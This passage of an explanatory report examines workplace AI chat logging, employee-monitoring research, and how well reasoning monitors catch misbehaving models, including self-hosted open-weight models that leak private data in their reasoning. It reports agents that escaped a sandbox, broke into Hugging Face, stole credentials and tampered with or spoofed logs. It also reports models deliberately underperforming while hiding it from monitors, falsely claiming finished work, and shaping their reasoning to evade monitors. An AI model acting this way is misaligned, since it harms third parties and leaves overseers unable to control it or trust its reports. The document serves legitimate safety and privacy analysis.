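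If Ruth types the same message into Copilot in Word, an audit entry records that she used Copilot there at ten past two, along with any files it opened. The text of her message goes into the hidden folder. Hale can't open that folder, even if he can see her calendar. An investigator with eDiscovery permissions can search it for his name, and the audit log records the search. The bank may also have a Communication Compliance rule against bullying. If Ruth adds that Hale shouts at people, the rule might send her message to a reviewer the same day, before she has decided whether to complain.

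Copilot protects Ruth somewhat better in this example, because the system logs the search. The advantage disappears if the bank exports the messages to another archive. Courts in Britain and the United States have also limited what an employer may do with messages it finds.

| | ChatGPT Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the messages | Anyone using software with a suitable key, which only an owner can create | Staff with permission to run legal searches or review flagged messages |
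| Default period | 30 days in the compliance log | 180 days for audit entries; the employer's policy governs the messages |
| Reasoning | No field in the published lists; Codex logs a count | Not in Microsoft's list of what it copies |
| What the employee is told | OpenAI's privacy policy mentions administrators' access | Mostly left to the employer |
| Record of the reader | OpenAI logs requests; the console shows when someone last used a key | Purview logs searches and reviews |

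Neither product appears to notify employees when someone reads their chats. OpenAI warns people who join a business account that its administrators may access their content, according to the privacy policy as quoted by ConductAtlas. In its advice to administrators, Microsoft presents the lack of any visible effect as an advantage. It rates the impact of audit logging on users as low because logging "operates transparently", which here means that users won't notice it. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* says that retention policies work "silently in the background". An administrator who followed this advice could set up the whole system without anyone telling the staff.

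### The employer's case: Eindhoven

Most employers who keep these records are probably more worried about leaks than about complaints like Ruth's. In the Eindhoven leak, council staff uploaded files to public AI sites, including files from youth care, which deals with children and families in difficulty.

Without a complete list of the uploads, the council would have struggled to tell a particular family whether its file was among them. It also lacked a contract with the AI companies giving it administrator access to staff uploads. The council then blocked public AI sites, including ChatGPT, but staff could still use Copilot inside the council's own systems.

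The move to Copilot is a sensible response. The staff had presumably been trying to get through their paperwork, which a ban with no replacement would not have reduced. A licensed assistant keeps the files under a contract, and Copilot's audit log would give the council a starting list of the files the assistant had opened and for whom. The families benefit from this at least as much as the council does, and they had no say in where their files went.

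Eindhoven is weaker evidence for keeping and searching everything that staff write. The council discovered the uploads from network traffic, before it had any archive of conversations. To trace a leaked file, it would need the file's name, the time and the account, and Copilot's audit log records all three without storing the conversation's text. The wording matters in some cases, such as when an employee pastes a family's history into the prompt instead of attaching a file. A leak-prevention tool can look for such passages and discard everything else. An employer that cites leaks as its reason for monitoring should be able to explain why it also needs a searchable archive of drafts, questions and complaints.

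### Hidden use and reactions to monitoring

Blocking websites on the council's network doesn't stop employees from using AI on their personal phones. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees surveyed, 57% admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. Almost half admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive company information to free public tools.

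Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index* had found something similar among 31,000 people in 31 countries. Of those who used AI at work, 52% were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 78% brought their own AI tools. Microsoft sells a licensed alternative to those tools, so it has a reason to publicize such figures, but the larger survey had similar results.

Employees may hide their AI use more from fear of being judged than from fear of monitoring. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with about 4,400 participants. People expected others to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and observers did judge AI users more harshly. An employee with that worry has a reason to hide AI use even where nobody logs it. If fear of judgment is the main reason, a company that introduces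 a logged assistant will learn more about employees who use it openly, while those most anxious about being judged keep using other tools.

Most research on workplace monitoring predates these assistants. Ravid and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, combined 94 samples with about 23,500 workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitored workers reported somewhat more stress. Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively. These findings count against the silent set-up that Microsoft's guidance describes, although an employer may log chats to catch leaks rather than to improve performance.

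Monitoring may encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under monitoring broke more rules. That could mean that employers watch troublesome staff more closely, so the researchers also gave about 200 other employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half of them that they were under surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they feel watched. The effect was weaker among those who thought they were being treated fairly.

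It is hard to know how far these results apply to workplace assistants. Most monitoring studies deal with methods like keystroke logging, cameras and phone monitoring, which capture what people do. A chat log also captures what they don't know, what worries them and drafts they decided not to send. Employees might guard this information more carefully. Or they might forget about the log, since nothing on the screen reminds them of it.

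The survey figures could be too low or too high. People who hide their AI use at work may also hide it from a survey, which would make the true share higher. But the 57% includes people who passed off AI text as their own, and some of them may have had their employer's permission to use the tool.

None of these five studies compared employees who knew that their employer archived their prompts with employees who didn't. An employer could run such a comparison when it introduces an assistant, by telling some teams about the archive a few weeks before the others and checking whether those teams use the assistant less or visit public AI sites more. AI use on personal phones would be harder to measure. If logging leads employees to ask sensitive questions on their phones instead, the employer loses the record it wanted, and the people whose files staff upload are no better protected than they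 were in Eindhoven.

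## GPT-6 Astra: how much a reasoning log can reveal

Employers who use ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot or Claude Enterprise receive little or none of the model's reasoning. With the newest models, they may be missing less than before, because a monitor may learn less from reading it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on September 3, 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

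OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the company's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. A serious flag means an action a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The result is encouraging, but if Astra is harder to monitor, the monitor may have missed more of what it did.

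### Five conditions for useful reasoning

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions that must hold before a model's reasoning is useful to a monitor, and examines what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published on each up to October 2026.

A reasoning log can reveal how a model does difficult work only if the model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for that work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra solved competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make the estimate too high. Davies and Bearman also mention press reports that Astra's design lets it do more of its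 thinking internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed.

People must also be able to read the reasoning. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol and uses more phrases whose meaning is unclear, though readers can generally follow it. Google DeepMind rates readability on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). According to Davies and Bearman, the company describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation", but calls the model's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models".

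The third condition is that the written reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. A model can reach an answer for one reason and write down another. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra diagnosed patients with and without seeing the patient's own guess. The guess influenced its answers, but its reasoning tended to justify them in a way that looked independent of it. Similarly, Ruth's remark that a builder "has always paid on time" might sway a credit assessment without appearing in the agent's reasoning. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's guess more often than Sol's did, so a customer who reads only answers would have learned more about the guess's role from the newer model.

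No model writes down everything it computes, and OpenAI considers it too strict to require that the written reasoning match the computation completely. If the reasoning skips an obvious step, a monitor that can fill in the step can still follow it. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that unfaithful reasoning appears consistently in Anthropic's models, though less in the more powerful ones.

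A related worry is that a model might learn to control what its reasoning contains. OpenAI tests this by instructing the model to reason in a certain way, such as only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability*, OpenAI had earlier judged that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk yet. Anthropic reported that the ability increased slightly from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Mythos 5.1, while Google DeepMind found no increase from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon for reasoning of equal length. The ability makes a clean log less reassuring, though a model that has it won't necessarily use it to deceive anyone.

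Fourth, the monitor must recognize harm when the reasoning reveals it. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways it can fail: it may not understand the reasoning, or it may understand it but misjudge whether the behaviour is harmful. They expect misjudgment to be the larger problem with current models. An employer could be better than the developer at judging harm. Ruth's bank, for example, knows which payments need a second signature.

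Finally, the reasoning must tell the monitor something that the agent's actions don't. Researchers call the improvement uplift.

### Uplift, with an example

Uplift is the share of harmful sessions that a monitor catches with the reasoning minus the share it catches without the reasoning. Suppose Ruth's bank tests a monitor on 200 harmful sessions, in which an agent did something nobody authorized. Using only the actions and answers, the monitor catches 120, or 60%. When it also has the reasoning, it catches 170, or 85%. The uplift is 25 percentage points.

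The comparison is fair only if the monitor raises the same number of false alarms in both tests, because a monitor that flags everything catches every harmful session. Suppose it wrongly flags 50 of the 1,000 ordinary sessions (5%) in each test. If the bank's staff run 2,000 sessions a day, it will flag about 100 ordinary ones, and an analyst who follows up every alert will read those employees' conversations even though the agent did nothing wrong.

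Some researchers combine detection and false alarms in one score, called g-mean². It multiplies the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags by the share of ordinary sessions that it doesn't flag. In the example, the score is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 without the reasoning and 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 with it. A monitor that flagged half of all sessions at random would score 0.25, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

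Anwar and colleagues show mathematically that uplift has a ceiling. They measure it slightly differently, as the gain in accuracy over a monitor that reads only the prompt, and they assume an ideal monitor. In that case

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2I),

where I is the information that the reasoning carries about the behaviour beyond what the prompt already gives. If I is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the uplift can be at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If I is zero, there is no uplift, even if the model needed the reasoning to do its work. An agent might write out a long interest calculation that it could not do otherwise, and that calculation might reveal nothing about why it chose a particular account to pay.

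### What the tests found

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured uplift directly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave agents a main task, such as looking up an election result, and a side task to do unnoticed, such as copying a phrase into a file. Another model, the monitor, then read the transcript without the side-task instruction and estimated how likely the agent was to have pursued something else. METR set each monitor's alert threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of honest runs.

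When GPT-5 was the agent, the monitors caught on average 52% of the successful side tasks without seeing its reasoning and 80% when they could see it, a gain of 28 points. METR corrected these figures in July 2026, but its list of main findings still gives an older estimate of more than 50 points. The test had only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR had not trained the agents to conceal anything. Many of them behaved so suspiciously that even a monitor without access to the reasoning caught them, so the result may not hold for more careful agents.

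Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, used a broader set of tests. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything. They used three kinds of test:

- They changed something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and asked whether the monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer.
- They chose mathematics and physics problems with few possible solutions, and asked whether the monitor could identify the method the model had used.
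- They set tasks that made misbehaviour easy to establish, such as programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating, and asked whether the monitor noticed.

From these results, OpenAI judged that reading a model's reasoning works far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. Monitors that read everything generally did best, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A smaller model set to think longer could match a larger one in ability and be easier to monitor, but it used more computing power in total.

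Reading the reasoning helped less when a model's tools failed and it falsely told the user that it had finished the job. A lie that simple takes little planning, so it may not appear in the reasoning. Such lies are probably more common in an office than sabotage. The transcript can be more useful for catching them, because it may show that the tool returned an error just before the assistant told Ruth it had checked the whole loan file.

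OpenAI ran an updated version of these tests on Astra, with Sol as the monitor. At most lengths of reasoning, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol, though the gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length. A monitor that read everything also generally did worse. The decline was mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the relevant evidence, and sometimes wrote almost none. A monitor that read only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol, so access to the reasoning added less for Astra. But some of that improvement didn't reflect greater openness, since in one test Astra scored better only because it was worse than Sol at hiding what it had done.

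OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. In one set of tests, Astra was told to sabotage copies of OpenAI's services. A monitor built for the test, with access to the full record, caught nearly every successful attempt. In another set, Astra was told to answer questions wrongly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of those answers, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The actions reveal little in such a case, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like a mistake.

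These results suggest that Ruth's bank could catch many of the most obvious harms from transcripts alone. A payment to an unknown account appears in the tool calls, so the bank could spot it without reading the reasoning. The reasoning would be more useful for detecting a deliberately careless credit check, which might look like an ordinary error. But Astra was also hardest to catch when it deliberately underperformed like this, at least when OpenAI told it to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal long reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the danger may be largely confined to tasks it can do without much written reasoning.

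Davies and Bearman found that no company had reported on all five conditions, although at least one company had reported on each condition. The companies use different tests, so a customer can't use their results to rank Astra, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well. Davies and Bearman note that public criticism didn't prevent Astra's release, and doubt that companies' concern for their reputations will be enough on its own to preserve monitorability.

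### The Hugging Face incident

An incident two months before Astra's release shows what a reasoning monitor might have caught. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, mainly an unreleased research model, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they set up an improvised message board on an internal server, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to the test and obtained some private data and login credentials.

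Greenblatt (2026), summarizing an independent investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

The agents' reasoning contained clear warnings. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Korbak and colleagues likewise observed that misbehaving models often state openly what they are doing. But OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running on these tests. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, the monitor would probably have caught the activity. OpenAI was alerted instead by unusual use of credentials on its own systems on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

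OpenAI's claim about the monitor is plausible but hard to check, because before the company searched the agents' reasoning, it had adjusted its monitor to look for the kinds of behaviour it knew had occurred. Someone would also have had to understand any alert the monitor raised. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant that was.

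*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a general method of cheating on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and even tried to tamper with logs. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a combined six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An employer should therefore be wary of any log stored where the agent can change it. Anthropic builds Claude's transcripts on its own servers, so they should be harder for an agent on Ruth's laptop to alter.

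After the incident, OpenAI put more computing power into monitoring reasoning. It now runs a monitor on all of Astra's work with tools, inside the company and for customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring customers' use requires significant computing power. If an Astra agent at Ruth's bank starts probing another company's systems, OpenAI might notice this in reasoning the bank can't read. The bank may still be able to help by setting the model to think longer, since longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor.

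### How much survives in a summary

Customers of a closed model can usually get at most a summary of its reasoning. No published study appears to have compared a monitor that reads such summaries with one that reads the raw reasoning from the same sessions. Guan and colleagues left out models that share only summaries, including the Claude 4 series and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.

METR's test comes closest, because METR had summarized reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raw reasoning from GPT-5. With Claude, the monitors caught 72% of the side tasks without the summaries and 78% with them. Claude was easier to catch than GPT-5 from its actions alone, which left less room for improvement, so the small gain doesn't establish that summarizing destroyed most of the reasoning's value. METR also warns that the figures for the two models come from different sets of runs and aren't directly comparable.

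A summary made only from the reasoning gives an ideal monitor no information about the agent's behaviour beyond what is in the reasoning, and it may leave something out. A real monitor might still sometimes do better with a summary. In METR's test, some of the weaker monitors failed because the transcripts with reasoning were too long for them to process, and a summary might have been short enough. A summary could also put compressed or unclear reasoning into plain language, although a reader would then have to trust that the rewording was accurate.

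A developer has both the raw reasoning and the summaries, so it could measure how much worse a monitor does with summaries. It would give the same monitor the raw reasoning from a set of sessions and then the summaries, keeping the false alarm rate the same. Suppose the monitor at Ruth's bank catches 60% of harmful sessions from actions alone, 85% with raw reasoning and 70% with summaries. The summaries would then preserve 10 of the 25 percentage points that raw reasoning adds, or 40%. If a developer published this figure for each model, customers could judge whether the summaries were worth storing.

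AISI reported that OpenAI's interface did not consistently provide summaries of Astra's reasoning, and that up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had planned to use the summaries to monitor its own cyber tests, and warned that gaps this large could undermine that plan. A customer who monitors long agent sessions could face the same problem. An empty summary is also ambiguous, because the model may have written almost no reasoning or the interface may have failed to deliver the summary.

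The customer could ask the model to explain its reasoning in the answer instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared such explanations with hidden reasoning in six models and found systematic differences, including in how much the model checked its own work and how often it went back to try another approach. For some models, one or two such features distinguished the two kinds of text with more than 90% accuracy. An explanation in the answer may help Ruth understand a decision, but it is a poor substitute for a log of how the model reached it.

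Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as government bodies, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the companies. Business customers aren't among their examples. Some developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR under agreed terms. A bank might therefore rely on an outside evaluator's findings about a model in general, but have no access to the model's reasoning for Ruth's payment.

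Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text, which customers of closed models can't see. This activity may contain signs of misbehaviour that the model never writes down. OpenAI is investigating such methods as an alternative to reading reasoning. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested small detectors trained on internal activity, as well as simple statistics on how often particular words appear in the reasoning. Both often did better than a language model that read the reasoning. The researchers chose nine tasks because such a model did poorly on them, so the comparison favours the alternatives. Ruth's bank could use neither method on a closed model, because it has no access to the internal activity and gets a summary instead of the original reasoning, whose words the statistics count.

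## Self-hosted open-weight models: the customer sees all the reasoning

A bank that wants to read an assistant's raw reasoning can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. In August 2025 OpenAI released two of these, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which both show the customer their full chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on a single data-centre graphics chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs on systems with as little as 16 GB, which many laptops have. OpenAI doesn't offer either model in ChatGPT or through its programming interface. It receives no data from customers' own copies unless they choose to share it, so it can't spot problems that the bank misses.

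Newer open-weight models work similarly. Cerebras, a company that runs models for other businesses, offers Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash alongside gpt-oss, and returns the reasoning of all four by default. It also hosts Google's Gemma 4, but the customer has to switch reasoning on. For some models, Cerebras has a "hidden" setting that leaves the reasoning out of the response, though the model still writes it. Customers of a host like Cerebras send their prompts to another company, so a customer that wants to keep everything in-house has to run the model itself.

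### How the reasoning reaches a log

Reasoning traces "really are just text", according to the programmer's essay *What Is Reasoning*, and a model produces them in the same stream as its answer. In gpt-oss, special markers assign each passage to a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for the answer. The bank's serving software, which loads the model and handles requests, has a parser that sorts the text by these markers. In vLLM, one such program, the response has separate "reasoning" and "content" fields, according to its manual, *Reasoning Outputs*. The bank's chat application shows the employee the content and can save or discard the reasoning.

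Separating the reasoning from the rest of the output also matters for safety. According to NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)*, NVIDIA's serving software removes the reasoning first and then looks for tool calls in what remains. vLLM also ignores tool calls in the reasoning. If an agent's reasoning includes a tool call for a transfer but the rest of its output doesn't, the software won't carry out the transfer by mistake.

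An administrator has to choose the right parser for each model, and small errors can expose the reasoning or lose it. In the "raw" format that Cerebras offers for gpt-oss, nothing separates the reasoning from the answer, so an application that displayed the output unprocessed would show the employee both. vLLM has renamed its "reasoning_content" field and warns that the old name may stop working. If the bank's logging program still used the old name after an update, it could save months of answers without their reasoning before anyone noticed.

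The bank's engineers decide where the reasoning goes next. They might send it to a database, a security system, a debugging tool or all three, and anyone with access to one of these can read it. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) note in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that companies commonly log reasoning or keep it in developer dashboards and analytics systems, and they list company insiders with access to the logs as possible attackers. Claude Enterprise limits who can create a key and records each query, but a bank that runs its own model has to build such controls itself.

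### Reasoning that OpenAI left alone

OpenAI did not directly train the reasoning of the gpt-oss models to follow its content rules. Its researchers had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. OpenAI hoped that leaving the reasoning alone would let customers build their own monitors.

However, the reasoning may contain made-up claims and language that OpenAI's safety policies would not allow in an answer. The model card therefore advises developers to filter, moderate or summarize it before showing it to users. A bank that follows this advice will give Ruth a summary or nothing, much as Anthropic does with the bank. Like the bank, she would have no original to check the summary against.

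Self-hosting makes the reasoning more predictable but not more truthful, so the doubts about reasoning as evidence that arose with GPT-6 Astra apply here too. Anthropic has repeatedly reduced what customers can see of Claude's reasoning, whereas the bank's copy of gpt-oss changes only when the bank changes it. A monitor that works this year should therefore still suit the same model next year. The bank could make the monitor less reliable by training its copy to keep the reasoning polite, which would apply the same pressure that OpenAI avoided.

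### The work that moves to the bank

OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that businesses may need extra safeguards to match the protections built into its hosted products. Misuse detection is probably the largest of these. OpenAI's classifiers don't run on the bank's traffic, so if an employee uses gpt-oss to write malware, only the bank can notice. OpenAI offers a partial substitute in gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a policy the customer writes. But the bank can monitor only its own staff, so it can't tell that someone is trying the same fraud at five other companies, which a developer with many customers might detect.

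The bank also has to handle incidents itself, because OpenAI provides no hands-on support for self-hosted models. If an agent pays the wrong account, the bank's staff must stop it, preserve the logs and work out what happened. They must also keep the system up to date, since OpenAI can't add protections to a downloaded copy or recall it. If attackers find a new way round the model's refusals, the bank has to filter the requests, retrain the model or replace it.

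Access control needs particular care because users can fairly easily get gpt-oss to break its standing instructions. In one test, OpenAI instructed the model not to say "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition, and the user tried to get it to say the phrase anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of the time. An instruction such as "never discuss salaries" is therefore weak protection, and the bank would do better to keep the assistant from accessing salary files at all.

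### Why OpenAI can hardly enforce its policy

OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss is two sentences long. The first expresses a hope that people will use the tools safely, responsibly and democratically, and the second requires them only to "comply with all applicable law". The rules for hosted models forbid much more. The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss also allows customers to modify and resell the models.

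Even this short policy would be hard to enforce. OpenAI has a form for reporting content that breaks its policies, but someone first has to notice a violation and know that gpt-oss was involved. A hospital attacked with malicious code would rarely know which model wrote it. If OpenAI did receive a report, the evidence would be in the customer's logs. OpenAI could complain or perhaps sue, but it would have no account to suspend.

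A longer policy would probably not have helped much, because OpenAI cannot see what customers do. The police and regulators already enforce the law, so the policy gives outsiders little extra protection. It does not protect employees whose employer legally searches their chats.

Employees gain some privacy from OpenAI's absence. No developer can keep Ruth's flagged conversations for two years, and one fewer company would hold the files of families in a case like Eindhoven's. But privacy then depends on how the employer treats its own logs, which now include the reasoning.

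### Private data in the reasoning

A model tends to repeat personal information in its reasoning, even when it leaves that information out of the answer. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 models, only some of which wrote out their reasoning. The researchers invented 20 people, each with 26 pieces of information, such as age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant or a doctor's appointment. Each of the 4,160 prompts asked whether an assistant should share one piece of a person's information in one situation. The researchers told the models to use placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values.

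The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow this instruction. Private data appeared in 19% to 78% of their reasoning traces, depending on the model, and in about half for most of them. Even DeepSeek-R1, which complied most often, used a placeholder in only about 5% of its traces. In 100 leaking traces that the researchers examined, the model had usually just repeated the private fact, as in "The user's age is 34."

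The reasoning also leaked into the answer in an average of 5.5% of cases. An attacker could extract it by adding a request to repeat earlier text. In about a quarter of cases, this attack revealed private data that a similar attack on the model's instructions did not.

When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models' answers revealed less private data, but the share of reasoning traces containing such data rose by about 12 percentage points. An employer that makes a model reason longer so that it is easier to monitor will therefore tend to store more personal information.

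Later studies found the same problem in newer models. Das and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to announce an employee's promotion without giving his name, staff number or email address. The model left all three out of the announcement but repeated them in its reasoning. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave several open-weight models invented records that included diagnoses, in settings such as a hospital portal and a company's personnel assistant. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected information only in the reasoning. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference.

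### A rota and a diagnosis

Suppose Ruth's bank runs a personnel assistant on gpt-oss-120b. The assistant has access to staff files and is instructed never to disclose health information. Ruth's manager, Martin Hale, asks it for next week's rota. Ruth's file contains a note from the company doctor.

The reasoning field of the response reads: "Dunne has chronic migraine and the doctor advises no work after six. I must not mention her health. Give her mornings." The content field reads: "Ruth Dunne, mornings. Sam Okafor, evenings." Hale sees only the rota, so the assistant has followed its instructions. But the bank's log now contains Ruth's diagnosis, filed under Hale's session. A month later, an engineer sees the diagnosis when he opens the record to find out why the rota double-booked someone.

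Ruth didn't use the assistant, so a search of her own sessions would not find this copy. If the personnel department later deletes the doctor's note, the copy will remain. When she mentioned her migraines to Claude while drafting her complaint, she at least typed the words herself.

Hiding the diagnosis from Hale may not be enough either. If he asked directly whether Ruth had a medical condition, a refusal might give him the answer. Otroshi Shahreza asked models whether particular people had a mental-health diagnosis. With reasoning switched on, one of the models, Qwen3 32B, refused to answer for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't.

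Yet the same log could protect Ruth. If the assistant had put her on evening shifts, its reasoning might show that it had read the doctor's advice and ignored it. A bank that removed all health details from its logs would lose that evidence.

### Cleaning the reasoning

The bank could remove personal data before it stores the reasoning. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters for this, from simple pattern-matching to a large language model acting as judge. GLiNER2, a small program that picks out names, numbers and similar items, did best when the researchers gave most weight to sensitive data such as card numbers. Claude Opus found more personal data overall, but a bank that used it would again be sending its reasoning logs to an outside company. All the filters performed poorly on DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning was the longest.

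Ahrend and colleagues did not test health information. It is probably harder to filter because, unlike a card number, a remark that Ruth "can't do lates because of her head" has no fixed form. The bank should also run its safety monitor before the filter, or the filter may delete the evidence the monitor needs.

Another approach is to train the model to include less personal data in its reasoning. Das and colleagues did this with 350 examples and report that personal data fell from 5% of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to less than 0.1%. A detailed written instruction produced no such drop. These figures call for some caution because the same table implies a leakage rate below zero for another model after training.

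In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to follow instructions while reasoning, such as writing in bullet points or in the voice of Albert Einstein. The training examples had nothing to do with privacy, but the models' scores on two privacy tests rose by about 22 points on average, and by 52 in the best case. Some of the models became less useful at their tasks.

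Both methods shape what the model writes in its reasoning, which OpenAI had avoided for the sake of monitoring. Puerto and colleagues point out that they taught models to obey explicit instructions and did not train them against a monitor. That difference matters, but a bank that uses either method should check afterwards that its monitor still works.

### A monitor the bank could run

*OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor small enough for a customer to run. It has about 4 billion parameters, compared with 117 billion for the larger gpt-oss model, and anyone can download it. The customer describes in ordinary language what to look for, which can be as broad as leaking private data or as specific as leaking a particular email password. OwlSight reads the task and the reasoning, and estimates whether that behaviour influenced what the model did. A trace that only mentions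 the behaviour shouldn't count. To train the monitor on long traces, the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces, scored each piece and combined the two highest scores, so that one incriminating passage could be enough to flag a trace.

The researchers tested OwlSight on 15,971 reasoning traces in 11 categories, using g-mean², the combined score for detection and false alarms. With specific descriptions, OwlSight averaged 0.70. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Qwen3.8-Flash, averaged 0.68, and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 0.49. With broad descriptions, OwlSight averaged 0.67 and Qwen3.8-Flash 0.55. The researchers designed the test around the same categories they used in training, which probably favours OwlSight.

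The scores for specific descriptions vary widely around the averages. The table gives some of them, with a rough estimate of the false alarms at a bank whose staff run 2,000 ordinary sessions a day. The estimate assumes that OwlSight is right equally often about harmful and ordinary sessions, which can't be checked from the published score.

| Behaviour | Score | Estimated false alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
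| Deliberate underperformance | 0.97 | 30 |
| Sabotage | 0.86 | 150 |
| Leaking private data | 0.75 | 260 |
| Deception | 0.49 | 600 |
| Cheating on the task | 0.18 | 1,150 |

OwlSight scored lower on cheating than the 0.25 expected from random flagging. It also doesn't read the final answer or the results of tool calls, so the bank would need a separate check on what the agent did.

### Who would read the alerts

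Suppose the bank watches only for sabotage, and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alert. Checking the 150 daily false alarms would take 25 hours, the work of just over three full-time analysts. Adding the search for leaks of private data would bring the total to about 68 hours a day, unless many of the alerts overlapped. Most of those sessions would be harmless, but the analysts would still see any diagnoses in the reasoning.

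The real number could be lower. Ordinary office work may be easier to clear than the traces in a research test, and the bank could raise the alert threshold. If it allowed false alarms in only 1% of sessions, it would have 20 a day, about three hours' work. But it would catch fewer harmful sessions, and would have to run its own tests to measure how many fewer.

The bank could also monitor only the agents that can do serious damage. If 100 of the 2,000 daily sessions involve payments, the sabotage monitor would raise seven or eight false alarms among them, which one analyst could check in little more than an hour. Someone would still have to maintain the servers, test the monitor after each change and answer alerts at night. A large bank already has a security team that could take this on, but a company with 80 employees and one IT manager probably couldn't. The smaller company could pay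 an outside firm to review the alerts, but that firm would then be reading the reasoning that the company had kept on its own machines.

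## Claude Fable 5: the dispute over who reviews signs of misuse

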